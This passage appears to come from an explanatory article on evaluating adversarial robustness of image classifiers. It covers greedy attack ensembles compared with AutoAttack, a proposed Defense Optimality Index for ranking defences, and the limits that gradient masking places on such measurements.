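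They first ran every attack on 17 networks and recorded the smallest distance found after every ten queries. An algorithm then builds the ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack or restart that raises the average optimality score most per query. Suppose 200 queries on attack A give a score of 60% and 500 queries on attack B give 80%. Attack A gains 0.30 points per query and B only 0.16, so the algorithm adds A first. If adding B would then raise the score to 85%, it would gain 0.05 points per query. A 200-query restart of A that raises the score to 72% would gain 0.06, so the algorithm adds the restart next. The strongest single attack can therefore be left out because it adds little to what the others have found.

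Something similar may have happened to DDN, which leads the L2 table in AttackBench but gets no queries in any of the L2 ensembles. The 4,000-query ensemble allocates 1,000 queries to ALMA, 1,400 to PDGD and 1,600 to the new Auto-PGD.

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 other networks, using 1,000 images for each. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. The table shows the number of networks, out of 13, on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

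| Comparison with AutoAttack | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality score, 4,000 queries | 12 | 9 |
| Optimality score, 12,000 queries | 12 | 10 |
| Accuracy at the usual budget, 4,000 queries | 13 | 4 |
| Accuracy at the usual budget, 12,000 queries | 13 | 5 |

Straight lines between measured points probably overstate the area under AutoAttack's curve, because accuracy curves tend to fall below such lines. This would make AutoAttack's optimality scores slightly too low. But the L2 result doesn't depend on those lines, since the ensemble also matches or beats AutoAttack at the usual budget on all 13 networks. The largest difference is on an ImageNet network that keeps 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 16.8% under the 4,000-query ensemble.

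At the usual L-infinity budget, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger than the 12,000-query ensemble, lowering measured accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more. Someone who needs only the standard CIFAR-10 figure has little reason to switch, but the ensemble produces the curve in one run.

### Ranking defences over the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues tested how far rankings depend on the budget by ranking 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten L2 budgets. Seventeen moved by at least five places. For L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places. The CIFAR-10 set mixes networks trained against different norms, which makes large moves more likely than among similar defences. Two networks can also swap places at budgets well below the usual one, where accuracy on unperturbed images largely determines the order. For L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues show only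 one pair whose curves cross above the usual budget.

Their alternative is the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest distance any defence achieves, as measured by the 12,000-query ensemble. These distances define the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real one. A defence's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier. If one defence has distances of 4 and 10 for two images and another has 6 and 2, the frontier has 6 and 10. The area under each curve equals the average distance, which is 7 for the first defence, 4 for the second and 8 for the frontier, so the indices are 87.5% and 50%.

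The index reverses the ranking of two of the CIFAR-10 networks. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained against L-infinity attacks keeps 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained against three norms at once keeps 58.9%. The second network loses accuracy more slowly as the budget grows, and it scores higher on the index, at 60.4% against 59.5%.

The index needs no chosen budget, but the question of which perturbations should count remains. All areas run to the point where the frontier reaches zero, so they include every distance. The area under a defence's curve therefore equals its average distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. Every defence has the same denominator, so ranking by the index is the same as ranking by average distance, a measure much like the one the DeepFool paper reported in 2015. Images that need very large changes can weigh heavily in this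 average, even if a person would no longer recognise the altered picture. The Sinkhorn results on CIFAR-100 showed that giving more weight to large perturbations can change which defence ranks first.

A defence's index also applies to only one norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranks first for L-infinity, with 87.7%, ranks 16th of 20 for L2.

### Perturbations that no attack in the pool finds

Both the optimality score and the attack frontier use the smallest distances found by known attacks in place of the true minimum distances. If every attack in a pool returned distances twice as large as necessary, the best of them would still score 100%. In the three-image example, a new attack that found a distance of 1 for the first image would lower attack A's score from 71% to 67%, although attack A had not changed. A verifier can compute the true minimum only for small networks. On larger ones, a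 score of 99% for an ensemble means only that adding the other attacks in the pool would improve it little.

A large pool helps little if its attacks share a weakness, and every attack in both pools follows gradients. If none of them found an adversarial example on the two-pixel classifier that rounds its inputs, the frontier would show the image as robust at every budget. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients, and suggest adding gradient-free attacks.

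In AttackBench, one version of Auto-PGD scores 95.8% for L2 on the k-winners-take-all network. All the attacks ran with default settings, and none was designed for this defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed an adaptive attack to bring accuracy close to zero on another network with the same defence. The frontier may therefore lie well above the true curve, so the high score doesn't show that Auto-PGD nearly solves the problem.

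The same caution applies to a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues propose for comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries lies below the established one's after 12,000, they would reject the new defence, since further queries can only lower its curve. But a stronger attack could lower the established defence's curve too, perhaps by more. The shortcut saves computation when both defences have informative gradients. If the established defence masks its gradients, the tester could reject the more robust network.
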